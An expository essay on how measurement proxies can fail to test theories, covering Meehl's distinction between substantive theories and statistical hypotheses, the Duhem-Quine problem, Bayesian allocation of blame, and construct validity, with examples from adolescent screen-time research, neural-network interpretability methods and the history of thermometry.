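# How Measurement Proxies Can Fail to Test a Theory

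## What it means to test a theory by measuring something

Scientists often test a theory by measuring a proxy, a quantity that they can record and that they assume changes with the quantity the theory is about. For example, they may use survey scores to measure happiness, or arrest counts to measure crime. If the assumption is wrong or unchecked, they learn something about the proxy from a successful test, but perhaps very little about the theory. Psychologists and philosophers of science have discussed this problem since at least the 1960s. It also affects interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

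### From screen time to a questionnaire score

One theory is that time spent on screens lowers adolescents' well-being. It is a theory because it goes beyond any data that could test it, making a causal claim about adolescents in general, including those no researcher will ever survey. Well-being is a construct, a property in the theory that nobody can observe directly. To test the theory, a researcher first derives a prediction, such as that adolescents who spend more time on screens will have lower well-being a few years later. The researcher then chooses a measure (a procedure that yields a number or a category) for screen time and another for well-being, and compares the results.

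In *Digital engagement and adolescent wellbeing*, Yang, Opondo and colleagues (2026) took these steps with 3,288 members of a study that follows children born in the UK in 2000 and 2001. At age 14, the participants kept a diary of a weekend day in ten-minute slots. The researchers grouped the participants by how they spent their time into frequent digital users (who averaged 567 minutes a day on digital activities), physically active moderate users (215 minutes) and in-person socialisers (125 minutes). They measured well-being with the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which the adolescents answered at 14 and 17. Twenty of its 25 questions add up to a "total difficulties" score between 0 and 40. After adjustment for earlier scores and family circumstances, the frequent users scored 0.59 points worse at 17 than the moderate users (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.97).

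The prediction was about well-being, but this result is a difference in questionnaire scores. This is easy to miss because researchers tend to report such results as findings about the construct itself. Yang and colleagues, for example, write of "poorer psychological wellbeing". Amy Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency* lists the questions in the caregivers' version of the questionnaire. One is about whether the child is often unhappy or tearful, which is close to what most people would mean by low well-being. Others are about fidgeting, stealing, and getting on better with adults than with other children. A restless teenager who prefers the company of adults scores worse on this scale but may be content. The gap of 0.59 points is a little over half the step from "not true" to "somewhat true" on a single question. The in-person socialisers spent the least time on screens, so on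 a simple reading of the theory they should have done best, but they scored 0.62 points worse than the moderate users.

Other researchers have measured different things under the name of well-being. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day diary study, used one question each evening about how happy participants had felt that day, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Disconnect To Reconnect*, a study of smartphone bans in Dutch schools, combined a rating of one's life with a question on loneliness and a list of 12 complaints such as headaches. Chang (2025), in *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, attributes the field's contradictory findings partly to such differences. Orben counted more than 600 million defensible ways to analyse the UK cohort data, most of them due to the many ways of combining questions into a well-being score, and ran about 20,000. The median association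 between technology use and well-being was −0.046 (0 would mean no linear association) when adolescents answered questions on their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction, and practically zero when caregivers filled in the difficulties questionnaire.

Screen time is also a proxy, at least when people report it from memory. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' estimates of their screen time with logs from an app on their phones. Their estimates for the past year correlated with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but the logged times did not. Researchers also disagree about what should count as screen time. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) objected that a companion paper by Orben and her co-author Andrew Przybylski had made the association look smaller than it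 is by combining social media with television and phone calls, and girls with boys. In the same data, they found depression twice as common among heavy users of social media as among light users.

### The theory and the statistical hypothesis

Even if everyone agreed on the measures, there would still be a gap between a theory and the statistical hypothesis used to test it. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) separated these two claims, which his colleagues tended to confuse. The substantive theory, T, is a claim about how some part of the world works, for example that screens make adolescents unhappy. The statistical hypothesis, H, is the much weaker claim that some number differs between two populations, for example that frequent users have a higher average difficulties score than moderate users.

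A significance test provides evidence about H. The researcher starts from the null hypothesis that the populations do not differ, and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If such a gap would be very rare, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and accepts H. Meehl complained that the small probability then makes researchers too confident in T. He wrote that no competent psychologist would say a result with p < 0.001 makes a theory 99.9% certain, but that many still come away with some of that confidence. Meehl (2003) summarized the point as "T ≠ H" in the outline of a talk.

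More data will not necessarily close the gap between a measurement and the quantity a theory describes. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, illustrates this with the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 critique of memory experiments. Two groups of people see a string of letters and try to recall it after 5 seconds and again after 20. Group A's recall rate falls more steeply than group B's, but that alone does not show that group A forgets faster, because the recall rate is a proxy for the strength of the memory. Unless the two are linearly related, memory may have faded just as fast in group B, or faster. A larger sample would measure the recall rates more precisely but would not show which group forgets faster.

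Meehl argued that the null hypothesis in psychology is practically always false, because almost everything about people is at least faintly related to everything else. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, with 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs. A big enough study of screen time and nearly any questionnaire will therefore reject the hypothesis of no difference in scores, whether or not screens do any harm.

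So rejecting "no difference in scores" supports the theory only if an argument leads from the theory to this particular difference. Meehl called the sequence of premises in that argument the derivation chain. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of screen time, where the missing link is an account of how exactly reducing it should affect well-being. Without that account, the paper argues, researchers cannot know which results would count for the theory and which against it.

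### How much a result confirms a theory

Philosophers commonly hold that evidence confirms a theory when it raises the theory's probability. This sense of "confirm" is weaker than the everyday one. A result that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 2% confirms it, even though the theory is still almost certainly false.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In terms of odds, with T for the theory and E for the evidence, it reads:

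P(T given E) / P(not-T given E) = [P(E given T) / P(E given not-T)] × [P(T) / P(not-T)]

The last fraction is the odds on the theory before the result, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The middle fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

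Suppose a reader gives the screen-time theory one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4. A very large study then finds that the average scores of frequent and moderate users differ. Given Meehl's point about the null hypothesis, some difference was practically certain whether or not the theory was true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

The finding that frequent users scored *worse* is a little more informative. Assuming the theory guarantees this result, its probability is 1 if the theory is true. To estimate its probability if the theory is false, Meehl imagined pairing theories and experiments drawn at random from two urns. Some difference nearly always exists, so even a worthless theory predicts its direction correctly about half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.5 = 2, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:4 and the probability of the theory from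 20% to 33%. The study has confirmed the theory, but the theory is still twice as likely to be false as true. Meehl compared such successes to a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Even the figure of one half may be too favorable to the screen-time theory. Yang and colleagues found that frequent digital users tended to live in more deprived areas, and hardship can raise a difficulties score on its own. The researchers adjusted for deprivation, but nobody can adjust for every such influence. If the remaining influences make the predicted direction 80% likely when the theory is false, the ratio drops to 1.25, and the reader's confidence in the theory should rise from 20% to about 24%.

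A more precise prediction would make a stronger test. Suppose the theory predicted the size of the gap within a range so narrow that the result would fall inside it only one time in twenty if the theory were false. A result in that range would be up to 20 times as likely if the theory were true as if it were false, and could raise the same reader's confidence in the theory from 20% to as much as 83%. Theories in physics often make numerical predictions of this kind, and better instruments narrow the range, which makes the test harder to pass. Meehl observed that in psychology better instruments mostly make the test easier to pass, because they help detect differences that exist whether or not the theory is true.

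### Neural networks and the tools for looking inside them

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The calculation runs in layers, each working on the numbers produced by the previous one. It uses fixed numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automatic training procedure sets by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good. Developers don't write the intermediate steps and seldom know what they are. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are called activations. The network's components include neurons, which have one activation each, and, in most language models, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

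*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for working out what the parts of a neural network do. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is about a dog. Ablation means disabling a part, often by setting its activations to zero, and observing how the output changes. Patching means copying an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched part matters to the difference between the two answers.

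Researchers use these interventions to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers say carries out a particular task. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much shallower network that learns to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope these features match the units the first network computes with.

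The gap between T and H also appears in studies that probe language models. Suppose a probe detects from a model's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether a sentence is about a dog. The researcher can safely reject the hypothesis that the activations contain no information about this. But the theory of interest is usually that the network *uses* this information to produce its output, which the probe's accuracy does not establish. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, researchers can successfully train probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Probe accuracy is a proxy for whether the network uses the information, just as a difficulties score is a proxy for well-being.

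Developers who want to know whether a new model is better at mathematics can give it problems with known answers and count how many it gets right. They can see from the count when a training idea is poor, even if it looked attractive beforehand. Interpretability researchers have no such outside score. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network that has learned from data, so they can't check a proposed explanation against it. They do score circuits and features, but those scores are also proxies, and researchers have to argue that they track the mechanism.

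The absence of an answer key matters more because wrong explanations often look right. A common way to interpret a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which this method gave plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen patterns of activation. In another case, people who examined the language model BERT assigned very different meanings to the same pattern, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. According to the review, as of early 2025 researchers in the field had commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

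Researchers have partial substitutes for an answer key. They can build small networks by hand, or compile a simple program into a network's weights, and check whether a method recovers the mechanism they put there. This tests the method, but applying the result to a large trained network assumes that the two networks are alike in the ways that matter. Researchers can also use an explanation for a practical task, such as editing a model's behaviour, and compare the results with those of other techniques. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparisons like these on real tasks as the most demanding standard, and report that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in them.

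## The assumptions between a theory and its predicted result

No theory predicts a questionnaire score, or the accuracy of a probe, on its own. The researcher also has to assume things about the measure, the participants and the situation, and the prediction depends on these assumptions as much as on the theory. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote the whole derivation as a formula:

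(T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and", and the arrow means "entails". T is the theory the researcher wants to test. A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories, which the researcher needs for the prediction but is not trying to test. There may be more than two. Cp stands for *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Cn is a statement of the conditions, such as who took part and what the experimenter did to them. The right side is the prediction that if one observable fact, O₁, holds, so does another, O₂.

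### A false grade and a storytelling test

Meehl's example is a theory that introverts and extraverts differ in how much they need company under stress. To test it, a researcher gives students a questionnaire on introversion and then tells some of them, falsely, that they got an F on a midterm exam. The students also take the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures, and the researcher scores the stories for signs of a need for company. If the theory is right, the bad news should change the scores of introverts and extraverts by different amounts.

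The prediction depends on at least two auxiliary theories, that hearing about an F makes students anxious and that the stories people tell about pictures reveal how much they need company at that moment. Meehl thought both were arguably as doubtful as the theory under test.

"Other things being equal" means that no other influence systematically affects some of the students in a way that distorts the comparison. The students can still differ in many ways, and the researcher hopes that most of these differences average out. An A student who hears about an F may not believe it, or may be furious with whoever marked the exam, and an angry person may tell different stories about people. A weak student may hardly react, because an F is nothing new. If such reactions are more common among introverts than among extraverts, they can hide a real difference in the need for company, or create an apparent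 one when the theory is false.

The statement of conditions can also be false. A research assistant who likes the theory may unintentionally break the news differently to different students or cut some of their stories short.

### Loose chains and doubtful auxiliaries

The formula makes the derivation look tidier than it usually is. According to Meehl, almost no derivations in fields such as personality and social psychology are deductively tight. In a loose derivation chain, some steps seem so obvious that nobody states them. They may rest on common sense, clinical experience, or just the everyday meaning of a trait's name. In the example, the theory is about "introverts" and the questionnaire has "introversion" in its title, so it is easy to overlook the premise needed to connect them. The UK study of screen time also has a step like this. The researchers compared difficulties scores at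 14 and 17, but the claim that screens lower well-being doesn't imply that the harm would show up three years later.

Meehl argued that such steps make a failed prediction harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in a premise that nobody wrote down. He did not blame researchers for taking these steps, which occur even in theoretical physics.

Writing down the auxiliary assumptions helps, but each can still be doubtful, and several together can be much less likely to hold than any one alone. Suppose a prediction needs three assumptions, each with a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, so that learning whether some are true doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A researcher could therefore consider each assumption quite safe even though the chance that all of them hold is only about one half. If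 the assumptions are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4, if no two ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always fail together.

### The Duhem–Quine thesis

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, drew a general conclusion from this dependence on other assumptions in the early twentieth century. His argument, now part of what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis, goes as follows:

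1. A theory entails an observation only in combination with other assumptions.
2. The observation that the whole group entails does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one member of the group is false.
4. Neither logic nor the failed prediction shows which one.
5. Therefore a researcher can always keep the theory, without contradicting the result, by giving up something else in the group.

One of Duhem's examples depends on what an instrument measures. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener tested this by making a polarized beam interfere with its own reflection from a plate of glass. If Neumann was right, a photographic plate should have recorded alternating light and dark bands. It recorded none, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the darkening of the plate shows the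 intensity of the light, and that intensity corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis fits the result if intensity corresponds to potential energy instead.

Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is diseased from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

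Duhem made this argument about physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it in 1951 to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then sees none. That person could give up the belief, or could decide that they are on a different street, that brick looks different from what they had thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

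Larry Laudan replied that this shows only what people could do without contradicting themselves, not that all these responses are equally reasonable. He argued that scientists have principles other than deductive logic for choosing between them. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is too quick, at least against Quine, who thought those principles were also beliefs that people could revise.

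It can be hard to tell in advance which assumption to give up. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity replaced.

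### Sharing out blame and credit

Duhem's argument leaves a researcher to choose which premise to reject, when any of them might be false. With probability theory, the researcher can respond less drastically by lowering confidence in several premises at once, by different amounts. According to Gershman (2018) in *How to never be wrong*, a Bayesian assigns credit and blame by degrees and applies the same rule to the theory and its auxiliary assumptions.

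The same method can be used on a question that Meehl left open. He wrote that a failed prediction from a loose chain cannot strictly refute a theory, but that it was harder to say how far a successful one supports it.

Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.6 and one auxiliary assumption, independent of the theory, has a probability of 0.8. The predicted result is certain if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

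If the theory is true, the result can come about in two ways. The auxiliary may be true as well (0.8), or it may be false and the result occurs anyway (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The total is 0.9. If the theory is false, the probability is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a success therefore raises the probability of the theory to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73.

A failed prediction has a probability of 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, so it lowers the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23. The probability of the auxiliary assumption also falls, but only from 0.8 to 0.62. The table also gives the figures for an auxiliary assumption that is certain and for one with a probability of 0.5.

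| Auxiliary beforehand | Theory after success | Theory after failure | Auxiliary after success | Auxiliary after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

In this example, a successful prediction supports the theory almost as much when the auxiliary assumption is doubtful as when it is certain. A failed prediction refutes the theory if the auxiliary is certain, but only lowers the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.43 if the auxiliary has a 50% chance of being true. Researchers who rely on doubtful assumptions can therefore gain almost as much support for a theory while putting it at much less risk.

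The value of a success depends far more on how likely the result was anyway. Meehl noted beside his formula that the predicted result should be improbable without the theory. If the result has a probability of 0.05 when at least one premise is false, a success raises the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.94, even with the auxiliary's at 0.5. If the result has a probability of 0.8 in those cases, the same success raises the theory's probability only to 0.63. The figures for failure do not change, as long as the result is equally likely whether the theory, the auxiliary, or both are false.

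That condition often doesn't hold, because a rival theory may explain a surprising result better than chance does. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows how much this matters with a case from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon appeared to be speeding up over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, until John Couch Adams found a mistake in his mathematics. The corrected theory conflicted with the observations, assuming that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling estimated that an astronomer of the time might have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and this assumption 0.6. He calculated that the conflict should have lowered the theory's probability only to 0.897, but the assumption's to about 0.003.

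The blame falls so unevenly because nearly all of the rival theories had the same difficulty, so abandoning Newton would hardly have helped. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of them (weighted by plausibility) could have accounted for the moon's motion without also giving up the auxiliary. The result doesn't depend on the theory's high starting probability. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.07.

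Dorling thought social scientists can seldom excuse a theory in this way, because a plausible rival usually predicts the result that contradicts it. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most other theories predicted a rise, so when living standards rose, much of the blame fell on Marx's theory itself.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that these calculations do not solve the problem of which hypothesis to reject, and that scientists often do solve it by testing the auxiliaries separately. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, similarly distinguish the logical problem, in which a researcher knows only that some premise is false, from the problem scientists actually face, in which other information usually makes one premise more suspect than another.

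Mayo is right that the probabilities need a source, and in Dorling's case they are a historian's guesses. But a Bayesian calculation can use the results of separate tests. The researcher in Meehl's example could check with a different group of students whether a false F makes them anxious. If this raised the probability of the auxiliary assumption from 0.5 to 0.8, a later failed prediction would lower the theory's probability to 0.23 instead of 0.43.

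Without such checks, researchers can easily protect a theory for years. In his 1967 paper, Meehl complained that psychologists admired ingenious experiments, which tend to need dubious auxiliaries. When a prediction failed, the researcher blamed an auxiliary and designed a new experiment to study it, which needed more dubious auxiliaries. Meehl thought that someone could build a career this way without ever refuting or supporting anything. Each excuse may be reasonable, but repeated failures still make the theory less probable. If a theory starts at 0.6 and fails three tests, each with its own independent auxiliary at 0.5, its probability falls to 0.43, then 0.27, then 0.16.

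### Why weak predictions get easier to pass

A typical prediction in psychology has a fair chance of succeeding even if the theory is false, and that chance grows with the size of the study. Most theories in psychology predict only the direction of an effect, so better data make their tests easier to pass, whereas in physics better data make tests harder to pass. This difference is the paradox mentioned in the title of Meehl's 1967 paper.

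The cause is what Meehl later called the crud factor, the background of real correlations like those he and Lykken found among Minnesota students. In another of his examples, about 25,000 men and 25,000 women answered the 550 items of a personality inventory at the Mayo Clinic. Their answers differed significantly on 507 items, including "I like poetry" and "I sometimes tease animals".

In the 1990 paper, Meehl again paired theories and experiments at random, this time for studies of realistic size. An imaginary researcher draws two variables and arbitrarily declares that a worthless theory predicts a positive correlation between them. Meehl assumed that the variables in the field correlate at 0.30 on average, positively or negatively. Splitting people into high and low scorers on one variable then produces a gap of about half a standard deviation on the other. With 37 people in each group,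 which was typical of the journals he looked through, a study detects such a gap about 64% of the time. Half of the gaps are in the declared direction, so the worthless theory succeeds about 32% of the time, far more often than the 5% you might expect from the usual significance level. With 100 people per group, the figure rises to 48%, and it approaches 50% as samples grow.

Real researchers confirm predictions from false theories more often than this, because they do not choose directions at random. Someone who predicts that two tests of ability will correlate positively is almost sure to be right, whatever theory the prediction came from. Researchers also often run a pilot study, drop the idea if the trend goes the wrong way, and otherwise choose a sample large enough to make the trend significant. Meehl described a nightmare case in which everyone does this with unlimited money. Every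 theory would then appear well supported, even if none had any truth in it.

True theories also pass more often in larger samples, so a success does not always become weaker evidence as the sample grows. It does when the theory, if true, would produce a larger difference than the background correlations do. Suppose a true theory would produce a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, while background correlations produce a gap of 0.2 in a random direction. With 37 people per group, a true theory passes about 96% of the time and a false one about 11%, so a success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by nearly nine. With 1,000 people per group, a true theory almost always passes and a false one passes half the time, so a success only doubles the odds. The larger study does contain better evidence, because it shows whether the gap is closer to 0.8 or to 0.2, but a researcher who reports only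 a significant difference in the predicted direction leaves that evidence out.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) admitted that he had read the 1967 paper several times without noticing this contrast with physics, and had remembered it as an attack on significance tests. On rereading it, he saw that physicists test the model they believe in and learn something when it fails, as when Kepler replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses. Psychologists instead test a null hypothesis they never believed, and when it fails they learn mainly that they have enough data to estimate a bigger model.

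A reader of the post objected that a prediction about a correlation's direction can still fail. If a researcher predicts a positive correlation and the true one is negative, more data make the error easier to see. That is correct, and such a test has some value if the opposite direction was a serious possibility, but little if common sense already favoured the predicted one.

Meehl offered few remedies in 1967. Gelman recommends that researchers build the best model they can, assume it is wrong somewhere, and collect data until they can improve it. He does not think psychologists should imitate physics, because precise models of human behaviour are gross simplifications that nobody expects to fit. Another reader replied that some psychologists do make precise predictions, for example about how quickly people reach simple decisions, though mostly in tightly controlled experiments.

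A study of screen time in Gelman's style would estimate the size of the effect in a model that also includes the influence of deprivation and the errors in people's reports of their own screen use. The data could then correct some of the auxiliary assumptions, but not the unstated steps in a loose chain, because researchers can only model assumptions they have noticed.

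## When a measure stands for a theoretical quantity

Every derivation chain that ends in a measurement assumes that the measure captures the theoretical quantity, or construct, it stands for. Psychologists call the degree to which a measure does this its construct validity, but they disagree about what makes a measure valid. Some have held that the measuring procedure defines the construct. Others require the scores to fit a network of laws about the construct, and still others require the construct to exist and cause the differences in scores. Which view a researcher adopts affects what evidence they need before treating a questionnaire score as a fact about well-being.

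### Defining a concept by its procedure

The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed the first view, operationalism, in 1927. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. He came to think that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it. On this view, length measured with a metre stick and distance measured by timing a beam of light are two concepts, even though physicists use one word for both.

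Psychologists took up the idea, as Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger for his experiments as the time since the last feeding.

If a procedure defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure is a valid measure of it. Suppose "well-being" means a low score on the difficulties questionnaire. Then Yang and colleagues measured well-being perfectly, but they did not test whether the teenagers were happy. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that concepts would multiply without end. Each way of measuring adolescents' well-being would define a separate concept, so results from one measure could not support or contradict results from another.

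Bridgman later admitted that he went too far in saying a concept is synonymous with its procedure. He also allowed scientists to use one name for two procedures, provided they first checked that the results agreed wherever both could be carried out. Later psychologists treated operational definitions as tools they could replace as they learned more. This weaker operationalism is good advice, but it implies that a concept means more than its procedure, so researchers again have to ask whether the procedure measures the concept.

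### A network of laws

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to tell whether a test measures a quality such as anxiety, for which no single observation can serve as the standard. They argued that such a quality, which they called a construct, gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and others to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. A measure is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

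They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. These results fit anxiety better than ambition. If the scores are also unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

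A very high correlation can be a sign that a test measures the wrong thing. Churchgoers should score higher than others on a scale of attitudes towards the church, but if the scale separated the two groups perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence test question that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

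"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" treats validity as a matter of degree, which researchers can sometimes estimate roughly. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. The share would then be between 36% and 84%.

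Psychologists seldom have laws precise enough to define a construct. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged this, writing that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is only when they know all the laws involving it. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have built even rough networks of such laws, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Defenders can reply that a vague network still rules out some interpretations, as the imagined results about social class did for ambition, and that researchers can make it more precise as they go.

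### An attribute that causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that even a large set of correlations does not show what a test measures. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions for temperature, because mercury expands as it gets hotter. Researchers who accept this definition have to study how the attribute produces the scores, not just what else the scores correlate with.

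The two accounts can disagree about the same questionnaire. Suppose that deprivation makes adolescents unhappy and, separately, makes them restless. Their answers to a question about fidgeting would correlate with their well-being, as a network of laws might predict. But if well-being did not affect fidgeting, the question would not measure well-being in Borsboom's sense. A probe of a neural network fails in the same way when it detects information that the neural network does not use.

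Critics object that Borsboom's conditions are hard to meet, because a researcher has to show that the attribute exists. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben raises this objection about language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. A defender could answer that interpretability researchers may find a mechanism for reasoning. Freiesleben replies that they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower abilities, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers.

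A stricter defender could say that if the attribute does not exist, researchers should stop claiming to measure it. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Which of them is right depends on the theory. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs a score that predicts success at that task, and it doesn't matter much what the score reflects. But a researcher who says a particular mechanism produces a model's answers is wrong if there is no such mechanism, however well the score predicts.

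The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Borsboom's conditions describe what must be true of a valid measure, and a network of laws provides evidence of whether a measure meets them. If an attribute causes the scores, the scores should correlate with the attribute's other effects, so a researcher who fails to find those correlations has reason to doubt the measure.

### Checking a measure with the theory it will test

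Researchers who validate a measure with a network of laws risk arguing in a circle. Suppose a researcher believes that screens make adolescents unhappy, so she accepts a questionnaire as a measure of well-being only if heavy screen users score worse on it. She then reports their low scores as evidence for her theory. Every questionnaire she accepts will give this result whether or not the theory is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result should not change anyone's confidence in the theory.

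She can avoid this by validating the questionnaire with other laws. She might check whether scores get worse after a bereavement and improve when treatment for depression succeeds. If they do, she can use the questionnaire to study screens, and the result can contradict her theory.

Cronbach and Meehl recognized that researchers usually test the theory and the measure together. If one is very well established, researchers may blame a failed prediction on the other. In most of psychology, neither was secure enough for that. One psychoanalytic theory linked paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and some psychologists believed that certain responses to the Rorschach inkblots revealed such feelings. If paranoid patients did not give more of these responses than other people, either the theory or the inkblot measure could be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to test any revision to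 either one on new data. They also warned test developers that it is dangerous to respond to a failed prediction by telling themselves "so much the worse for the theory."

But a harder form of circularity remains, because learning that bereavement lowers well-being already required a way to assess people's well-being.

### How temperature got a trustworthy measure

Scientists had the same difficulty with temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know how hot it was, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust. Hasok Chang, who has written a history of the thermometer, calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

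In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people got out of the circle gradually. They began with touch, which is a poor guide to temperature. Mercury in a tube rose when things felt hotter, so it agreed with touch well enough to be worth using. It then improved on touch, because different observers agreed on the reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Later, the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, explained why mercury expands. By then, if a hand and a thermometer disagreed, people believed the thermometer, even though touch had helped to justify using it.

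Rough knowledge can also correct a precise scale. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporize mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures, and built a scale on the assumption that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature above red heat. To convert his scale to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which he could measure at both the top of the mercury thermometer's range and the bottom of the clay's. The conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace, more than twice the temperature of the sun's surface.

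The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red. Wedgwood's scale put silver's melting point at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, and the extra fuel and draught of air needed to melt it could not explain such a gap. Daniell was right, since silver melts at about 1,760°F and the scale put a full red heat at 1,077°F.

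Daniell's argument relied on vague assumptions, such as that burning more fuel produces more heat. But none depended on how clay shrinks, so he could use them to check Wedgwood's scale without assuming it was right or wrong. In this way scientists can use their rough beliefs about a quantity to judge a new instrument, use the instrument to improve those beliefs, and then judge the next instrument by the improved beliefs. They can start without a perfect measure, but they need several sources of knowledge about the quantity that do not all depend on the same doubtful premise.

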